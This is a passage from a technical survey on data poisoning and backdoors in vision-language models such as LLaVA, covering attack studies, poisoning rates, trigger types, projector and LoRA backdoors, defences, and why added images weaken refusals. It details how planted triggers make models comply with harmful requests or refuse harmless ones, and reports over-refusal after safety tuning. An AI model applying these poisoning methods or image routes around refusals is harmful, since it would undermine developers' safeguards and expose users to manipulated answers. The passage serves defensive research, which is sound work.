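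*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made LLaVA-1.5 misidentify a chosen subject without using a trigger. In one test, the aim was to make the model mistake a car's "check engine" light for its low-fuel light. Each poisoned example paired a picture of a fuel light with a correct description, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. But the researchers had changed the pixels by up to 8/255 so that the encoder's vectors resembled those of an engine light. Training on these pairs taught the model to describe such vectors as a fuel light, so a driver who later uploads an ordinary photograph of an engine light gets the wrong answer.

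The clean training set had 3,500 image descriptions. With 30 poisoned examples added, the attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. With 50, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the warning lights and more than 95 per cent when the goal was to make the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. In other tests, the attack was meant to produce misleading descriptions, such as presenting junk food as healthy. The baseline for one of these was high because the unpoisoned model already described playing video games as good for physical health in about half the test images.

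The attack usually worked, though less well, when the researchers prepared the pictures on a different multimodal model from the one they were attacking. It relies on the adversarial perturbations described in the previous section, so a robust encoder should make it harder, but Xu and colleagues didn't test any defences.

A later test suggests that *Shadowcast* works only between similar subjects. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) used 200 images prepared with this method to try to make two models call cars bananas, but the attack never succeeded.

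### Backdoors with a trigger

*BackdoorVLM* compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the main comparison, its developers added about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, a rate of roughly 1 per cent. They trained the projector and language model and kept the encoder frozen.

The poisoned data was meant to plant five behaviours: refusing a harmless request, adding a fixed sentence to a normal answer, complying with a harmful request, calling a car a banana, and describing the Mona Lisa regardless of the picture. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA.

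| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful request | Car as banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual word in the question | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| A faint picture over the whole image | 1% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| A small patch of noise | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| A small patch of noise | 5% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 71.7% | 65.4% |

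With the patch, LLaVA complied with 32.3 per cent of harmful requests. This doesn't indicate a working backdoor, since LLaVA complied with 35.6 per cent of them before the experiment. Raising the share of poisoned examples to 5 per cent made the patch effective, but it also raised their number to 1,000, so the test can't show which of the two matters more.

The unusual word worked about as well on Qwen2.5-VL. The faint picture did much worse, succeeding 30 to 72 per cent of the time. When the developers trained both models on a word and a patch together, the word alone usually triggered the behaviour, but the patch alone almost never did.

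A trigger in the question is most useful to an attacker who is also the user, such as someone who wants help with a crime. To affect somebody else, the attacker has to get the trigger into that person's question or picture. This is easier with an image trigger, because a user may photograph a sign or download a picture without noticing the trigger in it.

Ordinary tests would reveal little, since LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about images fell only from 76.7 to about 75 per cent. The 76.7 per cent was measured before any of this fine-tuning, so the poison may not have caused the drop.

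### When the attacker's images look different

An attacker may not know what kind of images people will later give the model. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied this case by using an image generator to restyle the training pictures, for example as expressionist paintings. They poisoned 5 per cent of the examples and tested OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, on ordinary photographs.

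A small patch then triggered the backdoor in only 8 to 14 per cent of COCO photographs, depending on the style used in training. A faint picture blended over the whole image still triggered it 98 to 99 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model hadn't learned to separate the patch from the style of the surrounding image.

The patch's failure is little reassurance to developers, because the patch still worked when up to 90 per cent of the training images were restyled and the rest were originals. Most real tuning sets contain plenty of ordinary photographs.

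*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder change, from the photographs in Flickr30k to those in COCO. Its triggers, faint patterns computed with the model's own vision encoder, worked on 100 per cent of images with MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, and on 95.6 per cent with Qwen2.5-VL. A simpler trigger, a picture blended into the image, worked 99.6 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but only 3.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL. It had also done poorly on Qwen2.5-VL without a change of dataset, so success depends on the model as well as the images.

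### A backdoor in the projector alone

*ProjLens* (2026) examines how a backdoor works inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers froze the encoder and language model and trained only the projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. They also trained a probe to tell from the projector's output whether an image contained the trigger. The last column shows the probe's F1 score.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Attack success | Probe F1 |
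|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Refusal | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| Coloured patch | Added sentence | 98.3% | 82.1% |
| Icon in a random place | Describing a pink elephant | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Complying with harmful requests | 82.0% | 98.2% |
| Smaller coloured patch | Refusal | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Noise in one small area | Refusal | 7.65% | 56.1% |

The two noise triggers had the same strength and target behaviour, so how much of the image each covered probably explains the difference between them. The two patches are harder to compare because they were meant to produce different behaviours.

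*ProjLens* concludes that an attack succeeds only if the trigger leaves a distinct mark on the projector's output. Consistent with this, the probe did worst on the two failed attacks. But it averaged each image's visual tokens, which could hide a mark confined to one or two of them. Among the four successful attacks, a higher probe score did not correspond to a higher success rate.

The refusal backdoor barely affected general abilities, but the backdoor for harmful requests lowered LLaVA's score on POPE from 80.2 to 62.5 per cent. A developer who ran POPE would probably notice the drop.

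#### Splitting up the weight change

The researchers next looked for the backdoor in the projector's weights. They subtracted each table of original weights from the poisoned version and split the difference, $\Delta W$, into simpler parts with a method called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and moves the output along one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. For example, if an input vector extends 2 units along $v_1$ and $\sigma_1$ is 1.5, the first part moves the output 3 units along $u_1$. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. A table that needs only a few parts has low rank. The table in the projector's second layer could need as many as 4,096 parts.

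The weight change as a whole wasn't low-rank. In the second layer, the strongest part accounted for only about a fifth of the change in three of the successful backdoors, and less than half in the fourth. Yet subtracting two parts from one layer removed much of the effect of some backdoors. The next table shows performance on images with the trigger, and its last column gives the poisoned model's performance on ordinary images. The caption scores are CIDEr, which most papers multiply by 100.

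| Backdoor | Measure | With backdoor | Two parts removed, layer 1 | Two parts removed, layer 2 | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct answers | 6.0% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Harmful requests | Harmless replies | 28.9% | 81.1% | 52.2% | 99.2% |
| Pink elephant | Caption score | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Added sentence | Caption score | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

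The researchers also tried to rebuild the refusal backdoor in the original projector. Adding the strongest part of the change to each layer had no effect, but adding the three strongest parts produced refusals 75.4 per cent of the time.

For refusals, a small part of the weight change accounts for most of the backdoor. The evidence for this is weaker with the pink elephant and almost absent with the added sentence. Subtraction is also of limited use as a defence because it requires a trusted copy of the projector from before the poisoned training.

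#### A shared shift

The researchers then compared the visual tokens that the two projectors produced from the same image:

$$\Delta E = P_{\text{poisoned}}(Z)-P_{\text{original}}(Z).$$

$Z$ is the encoder's output and $P$ is the projector. Each row of $\Delta E$ shows how poisoning moved one visual token. The same decomposition revealed one dominant direction, which was nearly the same for every image, with or without the trigger. The average similarity between the directions for ordinary and triggered images was 92 per cent for the refusal backdoor and 99.8 per cent for the added sentence.

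With the refusal backdoor, this direction pointed towards words in the planted answer, including "I", "m" and "given". Every image therefore moved some way towards a refusal. On ordinary images, the average probability the model gave to each token of the refusal rose from 13.3 to 50.9 per cent, although the model still answered normally. With the trigger, the average reached 97.1 per cent.

The distance each token moved correlated strongly (above 0.95) with the length of the encoder's vector for that patch. If poisoning moved each token by a tenth of its vector's length, for example, a vector of length 10 would produce a shift of 1, and one of length 30 a shift of 3. *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger changes the lengths of some vectors, which moves their tokens far enough to set off the planted answer.

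This explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Even without a backdoor, a small change to a projector's weights will usually cause a larger shift in tokens produced from longer vectors. The comparison also used the projector before any tuning as its baseline, so some of the shared shift may come from the clean examples. A better test would be to lengthen the vectors of an ordinary image, without adding the trigger, and check whether the model refuses.

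### How many examples could an outsider supply?

At one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, an instruction set the size of LLaVA-1.5's would include about 66,500 poisoned examples. Someone who only posts pictures online is unlikely to supply that many. An outsider could control 0.01 per cent of a web collection by buying expired domains, and the same share of LLaVA-1.5's instruction set would be about 67 examples.

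Attacks have worked at lower poisoning rates. Xu and colleagues needed 50 poisoned examples in 3,500, or 1.4 per cent, and the text triggers in *BackdoorVLM* needed about 1 per cent. The lowest successful rate in these studies is 0.2 per cent, at which Liang and colleagues report success of up to 97 per cent. Their set of 350,000 examples would have contained about 700 poisoned ones.

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments on CLIP, described earlier, the number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset. If that also holds for instruction tuning, a few hundred poisoned examples might be enough even in a much larger dataset. None of these three studies tested this by adding clean examples while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

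A 10 per cent rate is more realistic for a contractor who labels data or for the publisher of a dataset that makes up much of the mix. It is also easier to reach in small projects. If a company adapts a model with 3,500 examples, an attacker would need only 350 of them to be poisoned.

An attacker could also plant hidden behaviour through preference data. Someone who labels pairs of answers could mark the harmful answer as better whenever the image contains a trigger, and preference optimisation would then make that answer more likely. These studies didn't test such an attack, so they don't show how many pairs it would take.

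### Downloaded projectors and LoRA files

An attacker who publishes a finished component can use as much poisoned data as they like. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained only BLIP-2's connector, the Q-Former, on 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned image-text pairs. The test data came from a different dataset. A small pattern in the picture made the model insert a fixed sentence into an otherwise sensible caption.

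On the Flickr8k photographs, the attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. The sentence never appeared without the trigger, and the caption score on ordinary images was 115.0, compared with 113.5 for the clean model. The training had kept the connector's effect on ordinary images close to the original's, so a developer who tested only those images would have no reason to suspect an attack.

A downloaded LLaVA projector carries a similar risk. Many different projectors work, so a developer can train or compute a new one before instruction tuning. If the developer keeps the downloaded projector, instruction tuning will change it, but there is little evidence on whether that would remove a backdoor.

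People also share changes to a model as LoRA files. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights $W$ fixed and trains two narrow tables, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights contains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An update this small is easy to share and can still hold a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* tests LoRA on LLaVA's projector and language model, with the small noise patch as the trigger and 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The attack's success rate was above 99 per cent for refusals, added sentences and harmful requests, 93.6 per cent for the Mona Lisa and 82.3 per cent for calling a car a banana.

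This agrees with *ProjLens*, which found that three parts of the weight change in each layer can rebuild most of a refusal backdoor. However, neither experiment tested applying a malicious LoRA file to a different version of the model. An unmerged LoRA file is at least easy to remove, because the original weights are still there.

### Which defences work?

*BackdoorVLM* doesn't test defences, which its developers list as a limitation. Other studies show that several older methods do badly on multimodal models.

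Lyu and colleagues tried two filters, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix, which flag examples with unusual internal features. Beatrix caught only 3.57 per cent of the poisoned examples. It was designed for classifiers, where an attack usually targets one category. A captioning model has no fixed list of categories to check.

Wang and colleagues tested two defences on LLaVA-1.5 against *MTAttack* and an older attack, VL-Trojan, using four triggers that each had a different target. The first defence used the detector that Huang, Erfani and colleagues built for CLIP's training data, and discarded the most suspicious 20 per cent of examples. The second was JPEG compression.

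| Defence | Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Lyu and colleagues' attack | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Beatrix | Lyu and colleagues' attack | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Discarding 20% of examples | VL-Trojan | 92.2% | 63.7% |
| Discarding 20% of examples | *MTAttack* | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| JPEG compression | VL-Trojan | 92.2% | 35.1% |
| JPEG compression | *MTAttack* | 98.1% | 96.4% |

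Compression did little to stop *MTAttack* because the attack's triggers were designed to survive it. Further training on clean examples didn't remove the backdoor from Qwen2.5-VL either. The attack's success rate stayed above 80 per cent even after training on twice as many clean examples as the poisoned run had used.

Jain and colleagues describe another repair method, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. This method may not work well on backdoors in a projector. For the refusal backdoor, *ProjLens* reports that the overall pattern of neuron activity was almost the same with and without the trigger, so there was no obvious group of neurons to remove.

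Newer filters examine how a model tuned on the suspect data responds to each example. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) measures how the model divides its attention between the system's instructions, the image and the user's question. A trigger tends to change this division, so examples where it is unusual are suspect.

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also looks at the output. Its method, EVO-Detect, compares the model's predictions for each of the first five tokens of an answer when it is given the full input, the text alone and the image alone. If someone asks what colour a truck is, removing the photograph should normally change the prediction, but it may change very little if a word in the question has triggered a planted refusal.

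Some harmless examples, such as a question about the colour of snow, behave the same way. EVO-Detect therefore compares each example with a small set of trusted ones and uses other harmless but unusual examples to set how much deviation to allow.

The hardest attacks in these tests needed a trigger in the image and another in the text at the same time. They succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time on average after filtering with EVO-Detect, compared with 71.8 per cent after TCAP and 81.3 per cent after BYE, an older method based on attention. EVO-Detect's result is the strongest for any of these filters, but the developer has to tune a model on the suspect data before checking that data, and needs some data already known to be clean.

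A developer can also try to prevent the backdoor from forming. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a training method that uses altered images to weaken the link between a trigger and its planted answer. The method is meant for datasets with few poisoned examples, where a training batch may contain one or none, and it doesn't require the developer to know the trigger.

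Data filters and changes to training protect only developers who have the training data. Someone who downloads a projector or LoRA file usually gets only the weights, so they have to either rely on the publisher's signature, as with an encoder, or retrain the component on data they trust.

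## Why does a language model refuse less often once images are added?

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests before they connect it to a vision encoder. Adding an image, even a blank one, can then make some models answer requests they would refuse as plain text. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured this with 1,110 harmful questions that make sense without a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 1.9 per cent of them unsafely when given only the text, 56.9 per cent with a blank image and 61.5 per cent with a harmless photograph.

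Not all newer models refuse less often when an image is added. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They ran five of the models with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. A plain white image clearly reduced refusals in seven settings and increased them in ten. The table shows some of the results.

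| Model | Harmful requests refused: text only | With blank image | Harmless requests refused: text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9% | 69.6% | 43.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 97.5% | 93.4% | 50.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 96.9% | 98.5% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
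| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.6% |

The researchers separated two possible changes, using formulas from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold $c$ is higher when the model refuses less overall.

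For the LLaVA model in the table, the blank image raised $c$ from 0.25 to 1.10 but left $d'$ at about 1.1. LLaVA still distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before, but it was more likely to answer both. In 11 of the 22 settings, the image had no clear effect on the separation.

Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. The longer input usually doesn't explain this effect. In 11 of 15 settings, filler text with as many tokens as the image moved the threshold far less or in the opposite direction.

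In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded from ten models that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but the two groups' measurements barely conflict. Both found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 97 to 98.5 per cent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found a large change in refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, which Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The wording of a request still matters most, but an image can change the outcome in borderline cases.

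Refusals fall more consistently when the image contains part of the request. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 text-only requests with versions that split the same request between text and an image.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% |
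| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Two models judged at least 97 per cent of the pairs to have the same intent. A request might still be harder for a model to recognise when the model has to combine two sources, so these drops may have more than one cause. *CSR-Bench* (2026) reports smaller drops of 9 to 14 points in its safety score for three models and a rise of 5 points for a fourth.

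### The modality gap

One explanation is the modality gap between image and text vectors, described earlier. The language model learned to refuse while processing text, so an image might move its internal states away from those that lead to a refusal.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR. Despite its name, it is a distance, so a lower value means that the two kinds of vector are more alike:

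$$\text{MIR}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FID}\Big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\;\omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\Big).$$

Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the vectors of the image and text tokens at layer $k$ of the language model. The factor $\alpha_k$ rescales them so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the averages and the spread of two sets of vectors. If each vector were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the image values have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the text values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

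The researchers compared MIR with the share of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts, each shown with a related picture from the web. The correlation was 0.78 when they measured MIR after projector training and 0.71 when they measured it after instruction tuning. The two MIR measurements correlated with each other at 0.93, so a gap that exists after projector training tends to persist.

These correlations come from about five models. With five independent models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and these models aren't independent. The paper lists MIR values for five checkpoints besides its own, but they come from three runs of projector training, because the full and LoRA versions of each LLaVA model share a projector. The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect both the gap and the refusals.

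#### Reducing the gap

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap directly, which is better evidence about its effect than the correlations. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to projector training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\big\|f_a^v-f_b^t\big\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the usual loss on captions. The second term penalizes the average squared distance between the $m$ visual tokens and the $n$ text tokens of the same example, and $\alpha$ keeps this penalty from outweighing the caption loss. ReGap needs no safety data.

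The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from a LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only column is for Vicuna, the original language model.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with web pictures | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Harmful prompts with generated pictures | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Harmful prompts with adversarial perturbations | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
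| MM-SafetyBench, request written in the image | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| FigStep, request written in the image | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average, including two tests not shown | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

The largest reduction was 16.3 percentage points, but the average was only 5.6, or about 15 per cent of the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. ReGap lowered the tuned model's MIR from 3.81 to 1.85. Since MIR is a logarithm, the total distance fell at least sevenfold. If the gap were the main cause of the lost refusals, narrowing it this much should have restored more of them.

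ShareGPT4V also fits the account poorly. It has the same design as LLaVA but different training data. Without ReGap, it had an MIR of 2.53 and gave unsafe answers 39.5 per cent of the time. LLaVA with ReGap had a smaller gap but gave unsafe answers more often.

ReGap may also work partly by reducing the picture's influence on the answer, whether or not the gap matters. Pulling every visual token towards every text token also pulls the visual tokens towards each other, so they may carry less detail about the picture. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA fell from 58.2 to 55.6 per cent with ReGap.

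### Shifted internal states

MIR compares image tokens with text tokens, but the decision to refuse depends more directly on the model's state when it starts to answer. Liu, Shang and colleagues had examined that state in 2024. They recorded the vector at the last input token and found that requests with and without images formed separate clusters. They then tried to undo the shift with a method called CMRM:

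$$h^* = h_o+\alpha\,(h_t-h_c).$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector for the original request and image, $h_t$ for the text alone, and $h_c$ for the text with a meaningless image. The difference $h_t-h_c$ estimates what the model loses when any image is present, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to restore.

With a separate correction for each request, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers fell from 61.5 to 3.2 per cent. This result is weak evidence when the original image is also blank, because $h_o$ and $h_c$ are then nearly the same and the formula just restores the text-only state. A single correction for the whole dataset is a more informative test, and it reduced unsafe answers to 5.4 per cent. But when Yang and colleagues tried CMRM on their own tests, the average fell only from 50.4 to 45.2 per cent.

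In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested a correction that removes the average shift an image causes in a model's internal state. Any large change to that state might disrupt the model's answers, so they compared the correction with random changes of the same size. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 16 per cent of the requests it had refused as text when they came with images designed to get past its refusals. The correction raised this to 62 per cent, while a random change left it at 16. The correction clearly beat the random change in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer.

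How much removing the shift helps is less certain. When the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, removing it raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers, the average increase was 8 points, and the model counted at least 81 per cent of answers as refusals even with the image included and the shift left in place.

*MMAligner* provides evidence that models can still refuse when an image is present. It identified the direction in a model's internal states that separates refused text requests from harmless ones, then shifted the states of harmless requests with images in that direction. The four open models in its table refused 68 to 92 per cent of these requests. Shifting the states equally far in the opposite direction or at right angles produced refusals at most 18 per cent of the time. Without any shift, 92 per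 cent of the harmful text requests to Qwen2.5-VL were past the point where refusals begin, but only 43 per cent of the versions with images were.

The shift an image causes in a model's internal state can also make it refuse more. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured how a blank image changed Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct's state at the last input token, then added that change to the model's state on requests without images. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random change had no clear effect. Subtracting the blank-image change on requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64.

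They also stopped all tokens after the image from attending to it. In MiMo-VL, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 67.9 to 96.0 per cent, slightly above the text-only rate of 93.9 per cent. The image came after the request in this test, so it couldn't have changed how the model processed the request's tokens. It must have reduced refusals later, as the model prepared or wrote the answer.

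These experiments support the idea that an image shifts the model's state, but they undermine the simplest version of the modality-gap account. Models became stricter in ten settings, whereas every clear shift should reduce refusals if image vectors only moved the model away from its safety training. Zhang, Feng and colleagues didn't measure MIR in these models, so their results don't show whether the size of the gap affects the size of the shift.

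### Overwritten refusals

Another explanation is that instruction tuning on images changes the weights responsible for refusals. A text-only test can isolate this effect. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, giving the same written requests, without images, to the original language models and to the versions inside multimodal models.

| Language model | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests not refused |
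|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, original | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| Tuned for LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Tuned after removing harmful examples | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna 13B, original | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| Tuned for LLaVA-1.5 | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Tuned after removing harmful examples | 6.5% | 83.2% |

Tuning therefore weakens refusals even when the user supplies no image. The pattern resembles the effect of a blank image. For the 7B figures, the signal detection formulas give a separation of about 1.95 before tuning and 1.98 after, while the threshold rises by 0.70. Tuning seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, without making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

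A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's tuning data as harmful. Retraining without them undid about a quarter of the damage to refusals in the 7B model and about three quarters in the 13B model. The classifier probably missed some harmful examples, but the remaining damage suggests harmless tuning data can also weaken refusals.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues also attribute the loss to forgetting (*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, 2024). All three multimodal models they tested gave more harmful answers than their original language models. LLaVA-1.5-13B's rate of harmful answers was higher than that of Vicuna, its original language model, by 6 percentage points on ordinary requests and 27.5 points on requests with a jailbreak prompt. But the multimodal models always received an image, either blank or relevant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from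 that of the image.

Other studies show that a language model's abilities drift during this kind of training. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, connected language models to an encoder for three-dimensional point clouds. They trained either the projector alone or the projector together with LoRA weights in the language model. Training both parts lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on following written instructions from 72.5 to 10.4 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 83.6 to 67.8 per cent, although its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Training the projector alone avoided this drift, and the resulting models recognised objects about as well. The researchers didn't test refusals, and a loss of instruction-following doesn't show whether a model became more or less likely to refuse.

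The amount of drift also depends on the original language model. Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, compared two versions of LLaVA-1.6 that differed only in their language model. The Mistral version did worse than the original Mistral on seven of eight language tests, while the Vicuna version matched or beat the original Vicuna on most of them. The researchers didn't test refusals either.

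Overwriting during tuning can't fully explain the drop in refusals, because the model's weights are the same with or without an image. In Liu, Shang and colleagues' test, the tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 1.9 per cent of harmful questions without an image. Tuning had left its refusals largely intact, at least for those questions, and they failed only when an image was present.

### Safety data without images

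Safety training may also have included too few requests with images. The model could then have learned to refuse in response to harmful words but not harmful pictures.

Li, Zhang and colleagues asked models to list the steps of an activity shown in an image. Some images were harmful scenes, and others were harmful requests written out as text. All ten models refused the written requests more often. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 61.7 per cent of them but only 10.4 per cent of the scenes. The researchers also looked for neurons that drive refusals, and found 48 to 130 per model for text but at most nine for pictures. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. These results are consistent with a lack of safety training on images, but models may also refuse scenes less often because a photograph can be more ambiguous than a sentence.

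The "Clean" LLaVA in the first table is the version retrained without the 247 flagged examples. Zong and colleagues also released a "Mixed" version, trained with about 3,000 added safety examples involving images. Adding a blank image lowered the Clean version's refusal rate on harmful requests from 61.8 to 29.3 per cent, but raised the Mixed version's from 87.2 to 95.4 per cent. It also raised the Mixed version's refusal rate on harmless requests, from 56.8 to 71.9 per cent.

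The model may learn to associate images with answering rather than refusing, because images in ordinary tuning data almost always come with helpful answers. Adding image examples that end in refusals could reverse this association. Comparing two versions of one model can't prove this explanation, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't explain the direction of the shift.

Later training also seems to affect whether an image makes a model stricter or more lenient. As the first table shows, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B have nearly identical text-only refusal rates, but a blank image makes Instruct stricter and Thinking more lenient. Reasoning alone probably isn't the cause, because turning it on made InternVL3.5-8B stricter with an image and GLM-4.6V-Flash more lenient.

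### Predictions for a frozen language model

Freezing the language model helps to separate the three explanations because their predictions differ when the user adds an image. All three predict that text-only refusals will stay the same, since a frozen model handles text-only requests as before. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) reports that freezing preserves these refusals and that training the language model weakens them.

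| Explanation | Prediction for requests with an image | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Modality gap | Refusals fall, and fall further when the gap is larger | Refusals fell in Llama 3.2 Vision; there is only weak evidence about the size of the gap |
| Overwritten refusals | Refusals stay the same | The drop in Llama 3.2 Vision contradicts this |
| Too few safety images | Refusals fall unless the connector's training includes refusals | These studies didn't train a connector this way |

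Meta kept Llama 3.2 Vision's language model frozen during image training, so overwriting can't have caused its refusal rate to fall from 76.2 to 49.3 per cent in the *MMAligner* test. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of combining text and picture, because the test images carried part of the request. Testing the same model with complete written requests and a blank image would remove that difficulty.

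The closest test of the gap's size with a frozen language model used MiniGPT-4, whose standard recipe trains only a linear layer. ReGap lowered its share of unsafe answers from 54.4 to 30.1 per cent, a much larger improvement than in LLaVA. But Yang and colleagues had only part of MiniGPT-4's training data, and their version couldn't follow the instructions in two of the three benchmarks. Some of its answers may have seemed safe only because the model performed poorly.

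A connector could also learn to suppress refusals while the language model stays frozen. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues' projector, described earlier, made a frozen GLM-5.2 tend to skip its reasoning because the tuning examples contained no reasoning. A projector trained only on images with helpful answers might discourage refusals in the same way. Researchers could test this by training two projectors for the same frozen model, one with refusals in its data and one without, and comparing how often the model refuses with each one when given a blank image.

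## Can safety training on images restore refusals?

Safety training on images can cut a model's unsafe answers almost to zero. But the tuned model usually refuses harmless requests more often too, and much of the gain can disappear when a harmful request starts with a different word or asks for a different kind of answer.

Some requests are harmful only because of the combination of picture and text. Suppose someone uploads a news photograph of a riot and types "Help me plan an event like this." The photograph is acceptable on its own, and the sentence would be ordinary next to a picture of a street party. A model can make the mistake of helping with this request, or the opposite mistake of refusing to help with an article condemning domestic violence because the accompanying picture is upsetting. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of failure. A safety training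 example for the riot photograph would pair the image and the request with a refusal, while an example with the same words and the street party picture would include a helpful plan.

### Supervised examples

In 2024, Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, the first safety dataset for tuning multimodal models. The dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers. It has only 2,000 training images because GPT-4V, which they used to prepare the data, was expensive.

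*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of VLGuard training on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On VLGuard's test, training lowered unsafe answers from 64.3 to 0.2 per cent and raised refusals of harmless requests only from 0.4 to 4.5 per cent. But on harmless requests from another dataset, SPA-VL, refusals rose from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent, a side effect that VLGuard's test mostly did not detect.

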